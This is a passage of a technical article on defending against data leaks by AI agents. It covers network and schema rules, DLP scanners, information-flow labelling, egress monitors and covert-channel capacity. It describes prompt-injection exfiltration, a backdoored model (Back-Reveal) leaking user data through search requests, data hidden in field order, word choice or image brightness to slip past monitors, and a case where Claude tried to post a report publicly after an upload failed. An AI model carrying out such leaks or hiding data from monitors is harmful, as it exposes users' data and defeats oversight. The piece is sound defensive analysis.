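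The policy has two main conditions. The account making the request must belong to the company's organisation, which blocks uploads made with an attacker's key. The bucket must also belong to the organisation, which stops an agent from using the company's own key to upload to an attacker's bucket.

An endpoint's default policy allows everything, so the endpoint restricts nothing until someone adds these conditions. The company also has to close the ordinary internet route to Amazon's storage, or the agent can bypass the endpoint. The policy usually needs some exceptions, because Amazon keeps certain software packages in its own buckets, outside any customer's organisation.

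Google's equivalent is VPC Service Controls. Kruiver's *VPC Service Controls* describes it as a perimeter around cloud resources and APIs that checks the network, the identity and the service boundary in addition to ordinary permissions. An agent inside the perimeter may have permission to read a customer database and write to a storage bucket in an outside project. The perimeter can still block the agent from copying the data to that bucket because the data would cross the boundary.

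Provider-side rules avoid the local CA and the store of decrypted requests that a proxy involves. But they cover only the provider's own services, so neither Amazon nor Google can apply them to GitHub or `api.example.com`. A company can bring its prompts under these rules by buying access to its AI model through Amazon or Google, if the agent supports this. It may then be able to remove `api.anthropic.com` from the allowlist.

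### Limits on methods, paths and fields

Account binding establishes whose account an agent uses, but not what the agent does with it. A rule on operations can be as simple as Cloudflare's example handler, which refuses every request except GET. This works very well for a package registry such as npm, where installing a package uses GET and publishing one uses PUT, so the agent can download packages but can't publish data in one. (npm's check for known vulnerabilities uses POST, so it needs an exception.) The rule doesn't work for an AI model's API, because prompts are sent by POST and would all be blocked.

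NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent* shows a similar rule for GitHub's API. The policy allows GET and blocks PUT, POST and DELETE. When the agent tries to write a file called `hello_world.py`, the proxy blocks the request and logs the method, full path, host and reason. An analyst can see from this log which file the agent tried to change and in which repository, which a log of hostnames would not show.

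However, the method is only a rough guide to the operation. GitHub has a second API, based on a query language called GraphQL, that uses POST even for reading. A GET-only rule blocks harmless queries to this API, but allowing POST so that they work also allows changes.

Path rules are more precise. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* gives an example with two rules for `api.example.com`. The first matches POST requests to paths that begin with `/v1/` and adds the company's API key. The second matches everything else and returns a 403 error. If the customer leaves out the second rule, requests that don't match the first still reach the service, but without the key. Vercel states, "Matchers alone never block traffic." An administrator who wrote only the first rule might well think it blocked all other requests to the domain.

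Even with both rules, the agent could upload `customers.csv`, because `/v1/files` begins with `/v1/`. The upload would at least go to the company's account, if the service accepts the key only from the header the rule sets. If the agent only needs to request reports, the company should list the exact path for that.

A schema rule specifies which fields a request may contain and what values they may have. For the spreadsheet service, the rule could require `folder` to be `reports`. On GitHub, it could let the agent create repositories only with the `private` field set to true, but the company would also have to block the separate request that makes a private repository public.

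Schema rules depend on the proxy and the service reading a request the same way. If a request repeats a query parameter, Vercel's firewall accepts it when any of the values matches. A request with both `folder=reports` and `folder=public` would satisfy a rule that looks for `reports`, but the service might act on `public`. A company that writes its own proxy can refuse repeated parameters.

All these rules need maintenance because a new version of an API can change its paths and fields. They are easiest to maintain for an agent that uses a few operations on a few services. Changing the rules during a task can also keep them short. Cloudflare suggests letting a sandbox fetch its dependencies from npm and GitHub at the start and then locking down its network access. The agent would then have far fewer ways to send out the company's data while working on it.

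### How Anthropic's git proxy checks a push

Some rules require a proxy to understand a service's data format. For example, when an agent pushes code with git over HTTPS, the URL path names the repository and shows that the request is a push, but the branch names are in the request body. The git client starts the body with a list of each branch to update, with the old and new commit IDs, and then sends the files. A path rule can therefore restrict the agent to one repository, but a rule about branches needs a proxy that can parse git's format.

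The git proxy that Anthropic built for the web version of Claude Code can do this. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* describes how it works now:

1. The git client in the sandbox has a limited credential, made for use with the proxy.
2. The proxy verifies that credential and checks the operation. The agent can clone and fetch normally, but it can push only to the branch the session is working on.
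3. If the operation is allowed, the proxy swaps the limited credential for the user's real GitHub token and forwards the request.

The proxy also limits GitHub API requests to repositories that the user has attached to the session, and requests for other repositories get a 403 error. It combines credential substitution with rules on the resource and the operation, so planted instructions can't make the agent push the company's code to an attacker's repository. The restriction applies at every network access level.

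The proxy's rules don't cover file contents, so an agent can push `customers.csv` to the working branch without breaking any of them. If the repository is public, anyone can then read the file. Pull requests also work normally, so the agent could put the data in a pull request's description. A company that builds a similar proxy should test features outside repositories, such as gists (GitHub's pages for sharing snippets of text), because a rule about repositories may not cover them.

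### Which rules would have stopped the Files API upload

In the demonstrations against Claude's code interpreter and Cowork, the agent sent a POST request to `api.anthropic.com` with the attacker's API key.

| Rule | Would it have stopped the leak? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse keys that aren't on a list | Yes | The attacker's key isn't on the list |
| Replace placeholders only | No | The request contains no placeholder |
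| Delete all credentials and add the user's own | Yes | The file goes to the user's account |
| Tenant header that covers API keys | Yes | The attacker's organisation isn't on the list |
| Tenant check at sign-in only | No | The agent never signs in |
| AWS endpoint policy or Google perimeter | No | Anthropic's own API is outside both |
| Allow only GET | Yes | The upload is a POST |
| Allow only the path for prompts | Yes, for this upload | The Files API has a different path |
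| Schema rule for prompts | Only if the proxy refuses all other requests | The upload isn't a prompt |
| Branch rule for git | No | The upload doesn't use git |

Path rules are weaker than the table suggests. On Embrace The Red, Rehberger writes that he first wondered whether an attacker could receive messages through the API under their own key, and then found that the Files API was more effective. Blocking only file uploads does not block the first approach, whereas account binding covers every path on the host. Account binding is therefore the better rule to set up first. Path rules can then limit what the agent can do in the company's own account.

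A GET-only rule would have fixed the code interpreter with little disruption, because its default network setting existed so that Claude could install packages, which mostly requires downloads. The same rule would have disabled Cowork, whose prompts are POST requests.

Users of claude.ai couldn't have applied any of these rules themselves, because the code interpreter runs on Anthropic's servers and its requests never pass through a customer's proxy. Rehberger therefore directed his account-binding proposal to Anthropic. The company's session token for Cowork does essentially what he proposed.

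### Leaks that follow the rules

Some leaks use an approved account and an approved operation. The easiest of these to produce is a prefilled Google form. A GET-only rule lets the request through, and an account rule may have nothing to check because many forms accept anonymous answers. A path rule can help because forms and documents have different paths on `docs.google.com`, so the company can block forms and still allow documents.

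Path rules help less when the legitimate request contains free text. An agent that searches a public site has to include its search terms in the request, and a proxy can't distinguish a search term from part of a password without inspecting it. A rule can cap the length of the query, but a short secret will still fit. This matters only if an outsider can see the request or its effects.

Account binding also allows a public post from the user's own account. The company can block operations that create public pages, such as new gists or public repositories, if the agent doesn't need them. It can't do this for an agent that maintains an open-source project, because publishing is the agent's job. The proxy would have to distinguish a code change that belongs in the project from one that contains customer records, but the two requests have the same account, method, path and fields.

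A third kind of leak gives an outsider access to a file that never leaves the company's account. Suppose the spreadsheet service lets users share files by sending a POST request with a file number and an email address. The agent uploads `customers.csv` to the company's own account, as it should, and then shares it with an attacker. Tenant restrictions don't prevent this, because they control only which accounts the agent can use.

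A schema rule can limit file sharing to addresses at the company's own domain and at a list of partners. This would stop strangers from receiving files, but it would also block the first legitimate file sent to a new customer. It would still let the agent mistakenly send one customer's records to another, since both are on the list. Sharing a file outside the company is infrequent, so the proxy could hold each such request until an employee approves sending that file to that recipient.

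A company therefore needs to judge the recipients wherever a permitted operation can name an outsider. It also needs to judge the content wherever outsiders can read what the agent writes or receive text it enters in a free-text field. Content matters even when the service's operator is the only outsider. For example, if the agent means to upload a test file to the company's account at `api.example.com` but attaches `customers.csv` by mistake, the key, method, path and fields are all correct, and only the file's contents are wrong.

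## Scanning requests for sensitive content

Data loss prevention (DLP) software searches outgoing content for sensitive data, so it could catch the wrong file in an otherwise correct upload. A proxy that terminates TLS can pass each decrypted request to the DLP software. DLP products usually combine several detection methods, because a method that recognises card numbers does not detect source code.

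Suppose the agent sends the spreadsheet service a bug report whose body contains three things the company wants to keep private:

- an API key, `q7Rv2LmX9tKd4WzB8nYc3HsF6gPa5JeU`
- a customer record: Maria Keller, customer number 40718, card number 4111 1111 1111 1111
- 2,000 characters of code from the company's billing software

### How each kind of scanner decides

A pattern describes the shape of a value, such as 16 digits in a row. For card numbers, the scanner also runs a checksum, a test that every valid number passes. Starting from the right, it doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up to get a total that must be a multiple of 10. In Maria Keller's number, the eight undoubled 1s add up to 8, the seven doubled 1s add up to 14, and the doubled 4 makes 8. The total is 30, so the scanner reports a card number.

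About one random number in ten also passes the checksum, so if the agent uploads a log with 1,000 random 16-digit order numbers, about 100 will pass. The scanner can rule out most of those by checking the opening digits. Maria Keller's number is also one that payment companies publish for testing, so it appears in a lot of harmless test code.

Pattern matching can find many API keys because services often start their keys with a fixed prefix. The key in the example has no prefix, so a pattern would probably miss it. It would also miss the source code, which has no format that distinguishes it from other people's code.

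For exact matching, the company exports its customer database, puts each value into a standard format and stores a hash of it. The scanner does the same to the words and numbers in a request and compares the results. The rule usually requires two or more values from the same row, because otherwise every mention of someone called Keller would raise an alarm. The example contains three values from one row, so a match is almost certainly correct. The company can also add its own API keys to the hashed values. Exact matching misses customers who joined after the last export and values in a format that the scanner doesn't standardise.

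The hashes need protection too. A five-digit customer number has only 100,000 possible values, so someone who steals the list of hashes could hash every value and look for matches. Mixing a secret key into each hash prevents this unless the thief also has the key.

Document fingerprints suit longer text. The scanner hashes every run of, say, 50 consecutive characters in the company's files and keeps a sample of the hashes. The code in the example contains 1,951 such runs. Changing one character alters at most 50 of them, so more than 97% still match. But if the agent renames a variable that appears every 40 characters, every run changes. Some code-comparison tools avoid this by first replacing all names with a neutral symbol. Fingerprints also cause false alarms when the company's files contain licence notices or open-source code that anyone may copy.

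A company can also plant marker strings that exist nowhere else, such as invented customers in its database. A request that contains one almost certainly carries copied data. The record in the example belongs to a real customer, so it wouldn't raise an alarm. If `customers.csv` has 20,000 rows and 10 of them are invented, a leak of the whole file will include a marker, but a leak of 100 random rows has only about a 5% chance of including one.

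Trained classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled as sensitive or harmless, while a language model can judge a request against a written policy. Either might recognise all three items, and even a summary of the customer record that shares no exact text with it. The company can learn the error rate only by testing. Running a model on every request need not be expensive. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) tested 23 models on agents' actions, using 1.43 million API calls for about $944, or less than a tenth of a cent per call, though a request with 100 KB of text would cost more.

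| Method | Key | Customer record | Source code | Common false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern with checksum | Probably missed | Card number found | Missed | Test cards, order numbers |
| Exact matching | Found if listed | Found | Missed | Few, if two values must match |
| Document fingerprints | Missed | Missed | Found unless heavily edited | Licences, open-source code |
| Planted markers | Missed | Missed | Missed unless it contains a marker | Approved transfers of marked data |
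| Entropy | Found | Missed | Missed | Images, compressed files, hashes |
| Classifier or language model | Probably found | Probably found | Probably found | Hard to predict |

### Entropy, compressed files and images

Entropy measures how unpredictable a string's characters are. In bits per character, it is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each distinct character's share of the string.

- `aaaaaaaa` has one character with a share of 1, so it scores 0.
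- `abcdefgh` has eight characters with a share of 1/8 each, so it scores log₂ 8 = 3.
- The search phrase `how to parse dates with time zones in python` scores about 3.7.
- The key in the example has 32 different characters, so it scores log₂ 32 = 5. A random key of that length would usually repeat a few characters and score about 4.5.

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with leaks by an AI agent, set a threshold of 4.0 bits for values longer than 10 characters. That threshold would flag the example key and allow the search phrase. But a 16-character password can't score above 4 bits even if all its characters differ, and neither can a hexadecimal key of any length, because hexadecimal has only 16 symbols. Lowering the threshold to 3.5 would catch many of these secrets, but it would also flag the search phrase.

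For whole files, scanners usually measure entropy in bits per byte, with a maximum of 8. Compressed files score close to 8 because compression removes repetition, leaving all byte values about equally common. Encrypted files also score close to 8. JPEG and PNG images use compression, and a modern Excel file is a ZIP archive, so entropy can't distinguish a screenshot or an ordinary spreadsheet from an encrypted copy of `customers.csv`.

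Some text files cause the same problem. npm records exact package versions in a lock file, which includes a long hash for nearly every package. An agent that commits the lock file for a project with 1,000 packages sends about 1,000 strings that look like keys.

A scanner can avoid many of these alarms by identifying the file type, unpacking archives and scanning their contents. It can also use text recognition to read screenshots. It can't open password-protected archives, so the company has to decide whether to block them or let them through unchecked.

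### False alarms on agents' traffic

There seem to be no independent tests of DLP products or secret scanners on agents' traffic. A search of recent preprints found none from 2025 or 2026 that gave false positive rates. The closest evidence comes from classifiers for related tasks, and it suggests that results on ordinary documents don't carry over to agents.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) covers detectors that scan incoming text for prompt injection. One, ProtectAI v2, wrongly flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of harmless tool outputs in one agent benchmark and 66.9% in another. Some other detectors flagged almost none. In a small test for *Parallax* (2026), a classifier trained on prompt injection text wrongly blocked 14 of 50 legitimate agent actions, including emails and HTTP requests.

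*StepShield* (2026), which covers rogue behaviour by agents in general, reports a false positive rate of 78% for a pattern-based guard and 5.6% for a language model. It estimates that 60% of the language model's alarms would be real if 8.1% of cases were rogue. But at the earlier example's rate of 5 leaks in 100,000 connections, a 5.6% false positive rate would mean about 5,600 false alarms a day, and fewer than one alarm in 1,000 would be real.

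Anthropic has published better figures for Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier, instead of the user, approves or blocks actions. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a fast check flags suspicious actions and a slower one re-examines them. Together they wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees' agents and missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. The fast check alone missed 1.8% of the leak attempts but wrongly flagged 8.5% of the real calls.

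Even a false alarm rate of 0.4% would produce 400 false alarms in 100,000 requests. Claude Code's auto mode makes them less disruptive by returning the refusal to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the task. Claude Code stops and asks the user only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, so an agent following an attacker's instructions can also keep trying until it reaches one of those limits.

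Sending every doubtful request to an employee may not work much better. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary approval prompts. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. Companies that want employees to review outgoing files should therefore keep such reviews rare.

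These are the developer's own figures, and other tests may give very different results. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a study by researchers at HKUST and ETH Zurich in which auto mode missed 81.0% of dangerous actions and wrongly flagged 19.8% of safe ones. That study covered tasks such as deleting branches and restarting services, so it doesn't contradict the result on leaks. Willison wants more independent confirmation of auto mode's later results. He suggests trying a project whose test instructions tell the agent to run what looks like a normal test command but is a malicious package that sends out all the data it can reach.

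### When the same bytes can be proper or a leak

Even a perfect scanner would need rules for where the data may go. A coding agent has to send source code to its model provider for the model to work on it. Sending the 2,000 characters of billing code in a prompt under the company's key is proper, but uploading them in a file to the same host under an attacker's key is a leak. A fingerprint scanner would report the same match for both requests.

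Anthropic describes this problem for git, where a push can be routine or a leak depending on which repository receives it. Auto mode's classifier now checks whether that repository is public, private or trusted. After Anthropic added this kind of context, the classifier's miss rate in attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%. In one incident at Anthropic, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, so Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, and the classifier blocked the attempt.

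A leak detector can be useless if it ignores where data is sent. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector that considered which operations an agent performed but not who received the result. When an agent looked up a stored deadline and emailed its own team, it performed the same operations as an agent leaking data to a stranger. The detector flagged 52% to 58% of harmless sessions in which the agent used its memory.

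One program can also filter different kinds of traffic differently. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code removes known secret patterns, file paths and email addresses from its error reports before sending them, but its feedback command sends a copy of the conversation, including code. The user can add up to seven days of a project's history. A company might accept code in prompts but not in feedback, so its rule has to check the type of request as well as the host.

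A practical policy lists types of data and, for each type, the accounts and operations that may receive it. For example, billing code may go to the model provider in prompts and to the company's private repository. Customer records may go only to the company's account at the spreadsheet service. API keys may appear in the header where a service expects them, but not in a file. This approach depends on the account rules in the previous section.

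Each prompt usually repeats earlier parts of the session, so a key that the agent has read may appear in the next 50 requests. Blocking them all would end the session. The proxy can instead replace the key with a placeholder in each prompt and raise one alarm for the session.

### Tracking where data came from

A more ambitious approach attaches a label to data when the agent first reads it and checks the label before the data leaves. FIDES, a system from Microsoft, works this way. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe two labels: who may read the data, and whether it comes from a trusted source. For an upload of `customers.csv`, the process would be:

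1. A tool reads the file and labels it as readable by the billing team and the company's account at the spreadsheet service. It also labels the contents as untrusted, because customers typed some of them.
2. FIDES stores the contents in a variable. The model that plans the work receives only the variable's name, so instructions hidden in the file can't influence it.
3. The model asks to upload the variable.
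4. A separate program compares the label with the list of people who can read the destination. It allows an upload to the company's account and refuses one to an attacker's.

If an agent using FIDES combines two files, only people allowed to read both may receive the result. FIDES also blocks consequential actions, such as bank transfers, if the model chose them after reading untrusted text. When the model needs information from such text, it can query a second model that has no tools. FIDES can limit the answer to yes or no, which leaves little room for planted instructions.

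Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks, using GPT-4o. Without the policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either. (AgentDojo had scored three as successful against FIDES, but the team reviewed them by hand and rejected them.) The checks also blocked legitimate work, as the completion rates without any attack show:

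| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES did better with a stronger model, completing 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1. But its security score was perfect partly because the team labelled as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks used. A company has to label its data without knowing where an attack will come from.

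CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), labels each value with its origin and permitted recipients. Each tool has a policy that checks these labels. *SPA* (2026) points out that the protection therefore depends on people writing a correct and complete policy for every tool.

In tests for *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. SecureClaw's developers ran this comparison and had to adapt CaMeL to the benchmark, so 29 may understate what it can do. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) also reports that agents complete substantially fewer tasks with CaMeL, though the drop is smaller for the strongest models. A newer system, *APPA* (2026), stopped all 720 attacks in one benchmark and completed 64% to 77% of tasks. Unprotected agents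 completed at least 90%, but 30% to 40% of attacks on them succeeded.

The extra work can use many more tokens. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which covers agents that operate a computer through its screen, a defence built on CaMeL added 1.88 times the tokens of an unprotected agent. One built on FIDES added 29.6 times, because it called the planning model again with the full history at every step.

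Coding agents are difficult for these systems. FIDES labels a tool's result according to everything the tool might have read. A shell command in Claude Code's default sandbox can read nearly the whole computer, so even a list of file names would get the label of the most secret file. Costa and colleagues also treat queries to the model as harmless, although a company could apply the checks to them too. FIDES doesn't cover what an outsider might learn from the order or timing of an agent's actions, or from the size of its network packets.

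A coarser version may suit coding agents better. The company can give the whole sandbox one label, based on the most sensitive data in it. A sandbox that holds `customers.csv` could then contact only the model provider and the company's own accounts, while one with only public code could publish to GitHub. This doesn't require tracking data inside scripts, but the company has to keep sensitive files out of the less restricted sandboxes.

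### Data split across requests

An agent that sends a secret in pieces can evade a scanner that checks each request separately. Lan and colleagues tested this with an agent based on qwen2.5:7b, a small open model. The user asked for a summary of a web page, and instructions hidden in the page told the agent to send a secret from its context to an attacker's server. The team varied where the instructions appeared, whether the page came through a redirect, and whether the agent had to split the secret into four pieces.

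The agent sent data to the attacker in 423 of 480 runs (88.1%) and in none of the 120 control runs with ordinary pages. In 95% of the leaks, its final reply looked harmless, so checking only the reply would have missed them.

Splitting the secret made the attack less reliable but harder to spot. Averaged over the set-ups, the agent sent data in 99% of runs with a single request and 77% of runs with a split secret. The first request contained sensitive data in 96.7% of single-request runs and 26.3% of split-secret runs. The exact size of this drop is doubtful because the paper gives a figure of 15.8% for the first three requests together, which is impossible under its own definition since those three include the first.

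The team also tested each defence in 30 runs of the single-request attack that had always succeeded. Telling the model to ignore instructions from web pages reduced leaks to 66.7% of runs. Putting tags around untrusted text made no difference by itself, but combining it with that instruction reduced leaks to 56.7%. A domain allowlist and a filter for suspicious addresses each stopped every leak. But the attacker's server was not on the allowlist, so the test doesn't show what would happen at a permitted endpoint.

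No data left with a keyword filter or an entropy check either, but these results are hard to interpret. The agent tried to send data in only 23.3% of runs with the keyword filter and in none with the entropy check. Both filters act after the model has written its request, and Lan and colleagues don't explain how the model could have known about them. The sample key in the paper, `SECRET_API_KEY_12345`, contains two of the filter's keywords, which a random key wouldn't. The sample key's entropy is only 3.85 bits, which is below the entropy check's threshold. Neither filter was tested against split secrets, but a four-character piece would be too short for the entropy check.

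A proxy can join the pieces an agent sends to one host during a session and scan the result, which works if the pieces arrive in order with little other data between them. It can also search each request for pieces of known keys, but very short pieces turn up by chance. A 32-character key contains 29 runs of four characters, and there are about 14.8 million possible runs of four letters and digits. A 100 KB request of random letters and digits would have about an 18% chance of containing at least one of the 29. Chance matches practically disappear with eight-character pieces, but an attacker can send shorter ones.

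Customer records are easier to protect against leaks split across many requests. A scanner that raises an alarm at ten records per request will miss `customers.csv` if the agent sends one row at a time. If it instead counted the different customers in all of an agent's requests over a day, it would catch the leak after ten rows.

Lan and colleagues suggest using labels for split secrets, since a four-character piece would keep the label of the data it came from. They didn't build or test this.

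### Back-Reveal and filters on incoming text

Some filters sold as protection for agents scan only the text an agent receives. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) shows why that isn't enough with an attack called Back-Reveal. The attacker fine-tunes an open model to contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that certain words activate, and publishes it as a specialist assistant. When a user's question contains those words, the model reads stored information about the user, encodes it, and sends it in what looks like a search request. The attacker's server, disguised as a search service, returns a useful answer.

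Zhang and Pei tested three open models on invented user data, with triggers for streaming, medical and education questions. The models tried to send the data in more than 94% of triggered queries in every set-up.

The defences were seven rerankers, which sort search results by relevance, and two filters, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard. All nine examined only the returned results, so they could not stop the initial leak in the outgoing request. A relevant answer from the attacker's server passed the rerankers and either filter at least 98.8% of the time.

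The filters did better when the attacker added an open instruction to ask the user for more personal details: 40.3% of those answers passed the rerankers and NeMo Guardrails, and 27.1% passed the rerankers and LLM Guard. The attacker then trained another model to replace the instruction with a subtle hint, such as a remark that network speed depends on the user's location, and the pass rates rose to 86.7% and 81.2%, respectively.

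Zhang and Pei conclude that defences have to work where the agent calls its tools. They recommend restricting search tools to approved hosts and preventing an agent that has read private memory from making arbitrary outside requests. They also recommend checking outgoing tool calls for long unreadable strings and for data taken from memory. They leave testing all these measures to future work.

A check for unreadable strings would probably raise many of the same false alarms as an entropy scanner, and a backdoored model could avoid it by hiding the data in ordinary words. Labeling data from memory and tracking the labels wouldn't depend on how the outgoing text looks, but the labels would have to stay attached however the model changed the data.

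## Data hidden in ordinary-looking requests

An agent can also leak a key without sending any text that looks like one. Suppose an attacker plants instructions for the agent to use "big" in a search query to stand for 0 and "large" to stand for 1. Each query then passes one bit to anyone who can read it. Exact matching, fingerprints and entropy checks don't detect this because the words are ordinary.

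### The confinement problem

Computer scientists have studied this kind of leak since the 1970s. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that it can't pass the data to the program's owner. He called preventing such leaks the confinement problem. He noted that a leak, unlike a malfunction that produces wrong results, generally leaves no evidence.

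One of Lampson's examples is the bill for using a program. The program's owner has to get a copy, so the program can encode data in it. Lampson thought that restricting the form of the bill could cut the leak to between a few bits and tens of bits, but that removing it would take much more. A program can also leak data by varying how heavily it uses the computer, because another program can read the pattern from changes in the computer's performance.

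Lampson used "covert channel" only for routes that nobody intended for communication, such as the changes in performance. He called the bill a legitimate channel. People now often use the term more broadly, and here it covers any feature of a message or its timing that nobody meant to carry information.

The simplest solution is total isolation, in which the confined program never calls another program. Lampson considered this impractical, and it would be for most coding agents too. He proposed instead that the customer determine everything that goes into each channel, for instance by calculating the bill from the owner's published specifications. If this is too hard to enforce, a customer who can accept some leakage can limit the channel's capacity.

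A proxy can set features of an agent's requests, such as field order, so that the agent's choice never reaches an outsider, or it can limit how much the agent sends.

### How to measure what still gets through

Residual capacity is the number of bits that can still leak through a channel after a defence has acted. Researchers measure it with mutual information. If X is the hidden bit and Y is what the receiver reads after the defence has acted, the formula is:

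I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X) is the receiver's uncertainty before the message arrives, which is 1 bit if 0 and 1 are equally likely. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains after reading it. The difference is how much the receiver has learned:

- If the receiver always reads the bit correctly, no uncertainty remains and the message has leaked 1 bit.
- If the receiver is right 90% of the time, whichever bit the agent sent, the message has leaked about 0.53 bits.
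- If the receiver is right half the time, they could have done as well by guessing, and the message has leaked nothing.

A receiver who is always wrong can swap the 0s and 1s, and so learns 1 bit, the same as a receiver who is always right. A defence therefore has to reduce the receiver to guessing.

Moskowitz and Kang (1994) explain in *Covert Channels* that capacity is the highest mutual information the sender can achieve by changing how often they use each symbol. Testing one encoder (a program that hides data in messages) can prove that a channel is open, but it measures only what that encoder achieved, and a better one might get more data through.

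### Eight fields in a chosen order

Suppose the body of each request to `api.example.com` has eight named fields in JSON, a common text format for data. The service finds each value by its name, so the order of the fields makes no difference to it. Eight fields have 8! = 40,320 possible orders, and by choosing one the agent can send:

log₂(40,320) ≈ 15.3 bits

Leaking a 256-bit key takes 17 messages at 15.3 bits each (256 ÷ 15.3 ≈ 16.7), or 18 if each message has to carry a whole number of bits. Every request has the correct account, path and values, and changing the order doesn't change its length, so neither a content scanner nor a volume alarm would detect anything.

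A proxy that terminates TLS can close this channel by sorting the fields alphabetically before forwarding the request. All 40,320 orders then produce the same request, so the receiver learns nothing from the order. The proxy can do this to every request without changing what the service does, so it doesn't need to detect a leak.

The proxy can't reorder signed requests, such as those to Amazon's cloud, without breaking them. It also can't safely sort a list whose order might matter. A list of 58 different rows has more than 2²⁵⁶ possible orders, so a short spreadsheet could carry the whole key in the order of its rows.

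### A monitor that rewrites outgoing messages

*enclawed* (Metere, 2026) presents a security-hardened version of OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant. In May 2026, Metere described an egress monitor for this system that extends the idea behind sorting fields to many other carriers of hidden data.

The monitor can pass outgoing text through ten stages. Some remove invisible characters, replace look-alike letters and put JSON fields in a fixed order. Others look for credentials, add noise to spacing and punctuation, and replace synonyms with one standard word. The monitor also estimates how many hidden bits each message could hold, and a rate limiter caps the total for each destination.

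Images and audio need a different approach because no content check can reliably tell a real picture from one made to carry data. When the system starts, it fixes a list of trusted signing keys and permitted kinds of media, such as charts or synthesised speech. The monitor passes media with a valid signature unchanged and alters everything else to destroy hidden data, for example by slightly reducing the number of colours in an image and removing sounds that people can't hear.

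Metere tested the monitor with fifteen encoders, each paired with a decoder to recover the hidden bits. The text tests used 20 trials for each combination of channel and mode. In the default mode, the monitor makes only changes that should be harmless to ordinary messages, and it logs what the other stages would have done. In full enforcement, every text stage can change or block messages.

| Text carrier | Capacity removed in default mode | Capacity removed in full enforcement |
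|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | 100% | 100% |
| Look-alike letters | 100% | 100% |
| Order of JSON fields | 100% | 100% |
| Spacing and punctuation | 0% | 100% |
| Word choice | 0% | 100% |
| Blocks of encoded text | 0% | 100% |
| Timing | Not reported | 100% |

On average, the default mode removed 60.2% of the capacity and full enforcement removed 100%. But the default mode closed each channel in the table either completely or not at all, so an attacker who picks an open channel can get the whole secret. The average is therefore a poor measure of how well the default mode protects a key.

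The default mode flagged every trial on the channels it left open, so an analyst could learn of the leak from the log, but only after the data had gone. Every trial contained a hidden message, so a monitor that flagged all traffic would have scored just as well. Metere acknowledges that the estimates of hidden bits are deliberately high and can count harmless attachments and random identifiers. The stages that rely on these estimates therefore only log at first.

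### Why the measured zero is not a guarantee

Metere's company makes the system, and Metere wrote both the defences and the encoders used to test them. There seems to be no independent test of the monitor yet.

The zero result also applies only to the encoders in the test. The image defence removes the finest differences in colour, and two encoders that used those differences failed. Metere concedes that an attacker using slightly coarser differences could recover everything. A company can remove those too, but the damage to the image eventually becomes visible.

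The word-choice defence is similarly limited, because it can standardise only the synonyms and grammatical forms in its rules. In an optional stage, a language model rephrases the whole message, which should also remove hidden patterns that the rules don't cover. Metere left this stage out of the benchmark because its output varies and it needs a live model. The stage also adds delay and cost, the model might follow instructions in the text, and if the model fails, the message goes out unchanged.

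Even in the test, one channel stayed open, because an agent that sends a series of images can encode data in their overall brightness. Making every image equally bright would close the channel but ruin the images, so the monitor allows only eight brightness levels, which limits the leak to 3 bits per image. An agent could still send a 256-bit key in 86 images.

Metere lists several other gaps. The text stages don't cover interactive elements or the metadata around a message, which need their own checks. An attacker who takes over a program that can sign media can use it to sign anything until the program restarts. The monitor can't protect a computer that an attacker already controls. An agent can always convey one bit by choosing whether to send a message.

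The monitor checks messages as the assistant sends them, so if a coding agent runs a script that opens its own connection, the script would probably bypass it. A company would need to apply the same rules at a proxy that handles all the agent's traffic.

### A separate test of rewriting

Dimgba and Williams (2026), in *STEGOGUARD-LM*, tested a similar defence with different software. They hid short messages in the answers of two small language models, then had another model rephrase the answers. In one set of 104 answers, the choice of synonyms carried the message, and rephrasing all the answers prevented the receiver from recovering 103 of the messages.

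Rewriting every answer is expensive and can change its meaning, so a company might prefer to rewrite only suspicious ones. The researchers tested this with a detector at two settings:

| What the system rewrote | Synonym messages stopped | Clean answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer | 103 of 104 | 104 of 104 |
| Answers flagged by a sensitive detector | 72 of 104 | 35 of 104 |
| Answers flagged by a cautious detector | 1 of 104 | 1 of 104 |

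The defence was almost useless against data hidden in word choice because the detector was cautious, although the rewriting itself worked well. The detector did better against a method that hides data throughout the model's choice of words, flagging 51 of 104 such answers. A detector can therefore have a good average detection rate and still leave one channel nearly unprotected.

In another test with 48 answers, an attacker who switched methods after each failure recovered 12 whole messages in the last round, compared with 6 for one who repeated the same attempt. The difference wasn't statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

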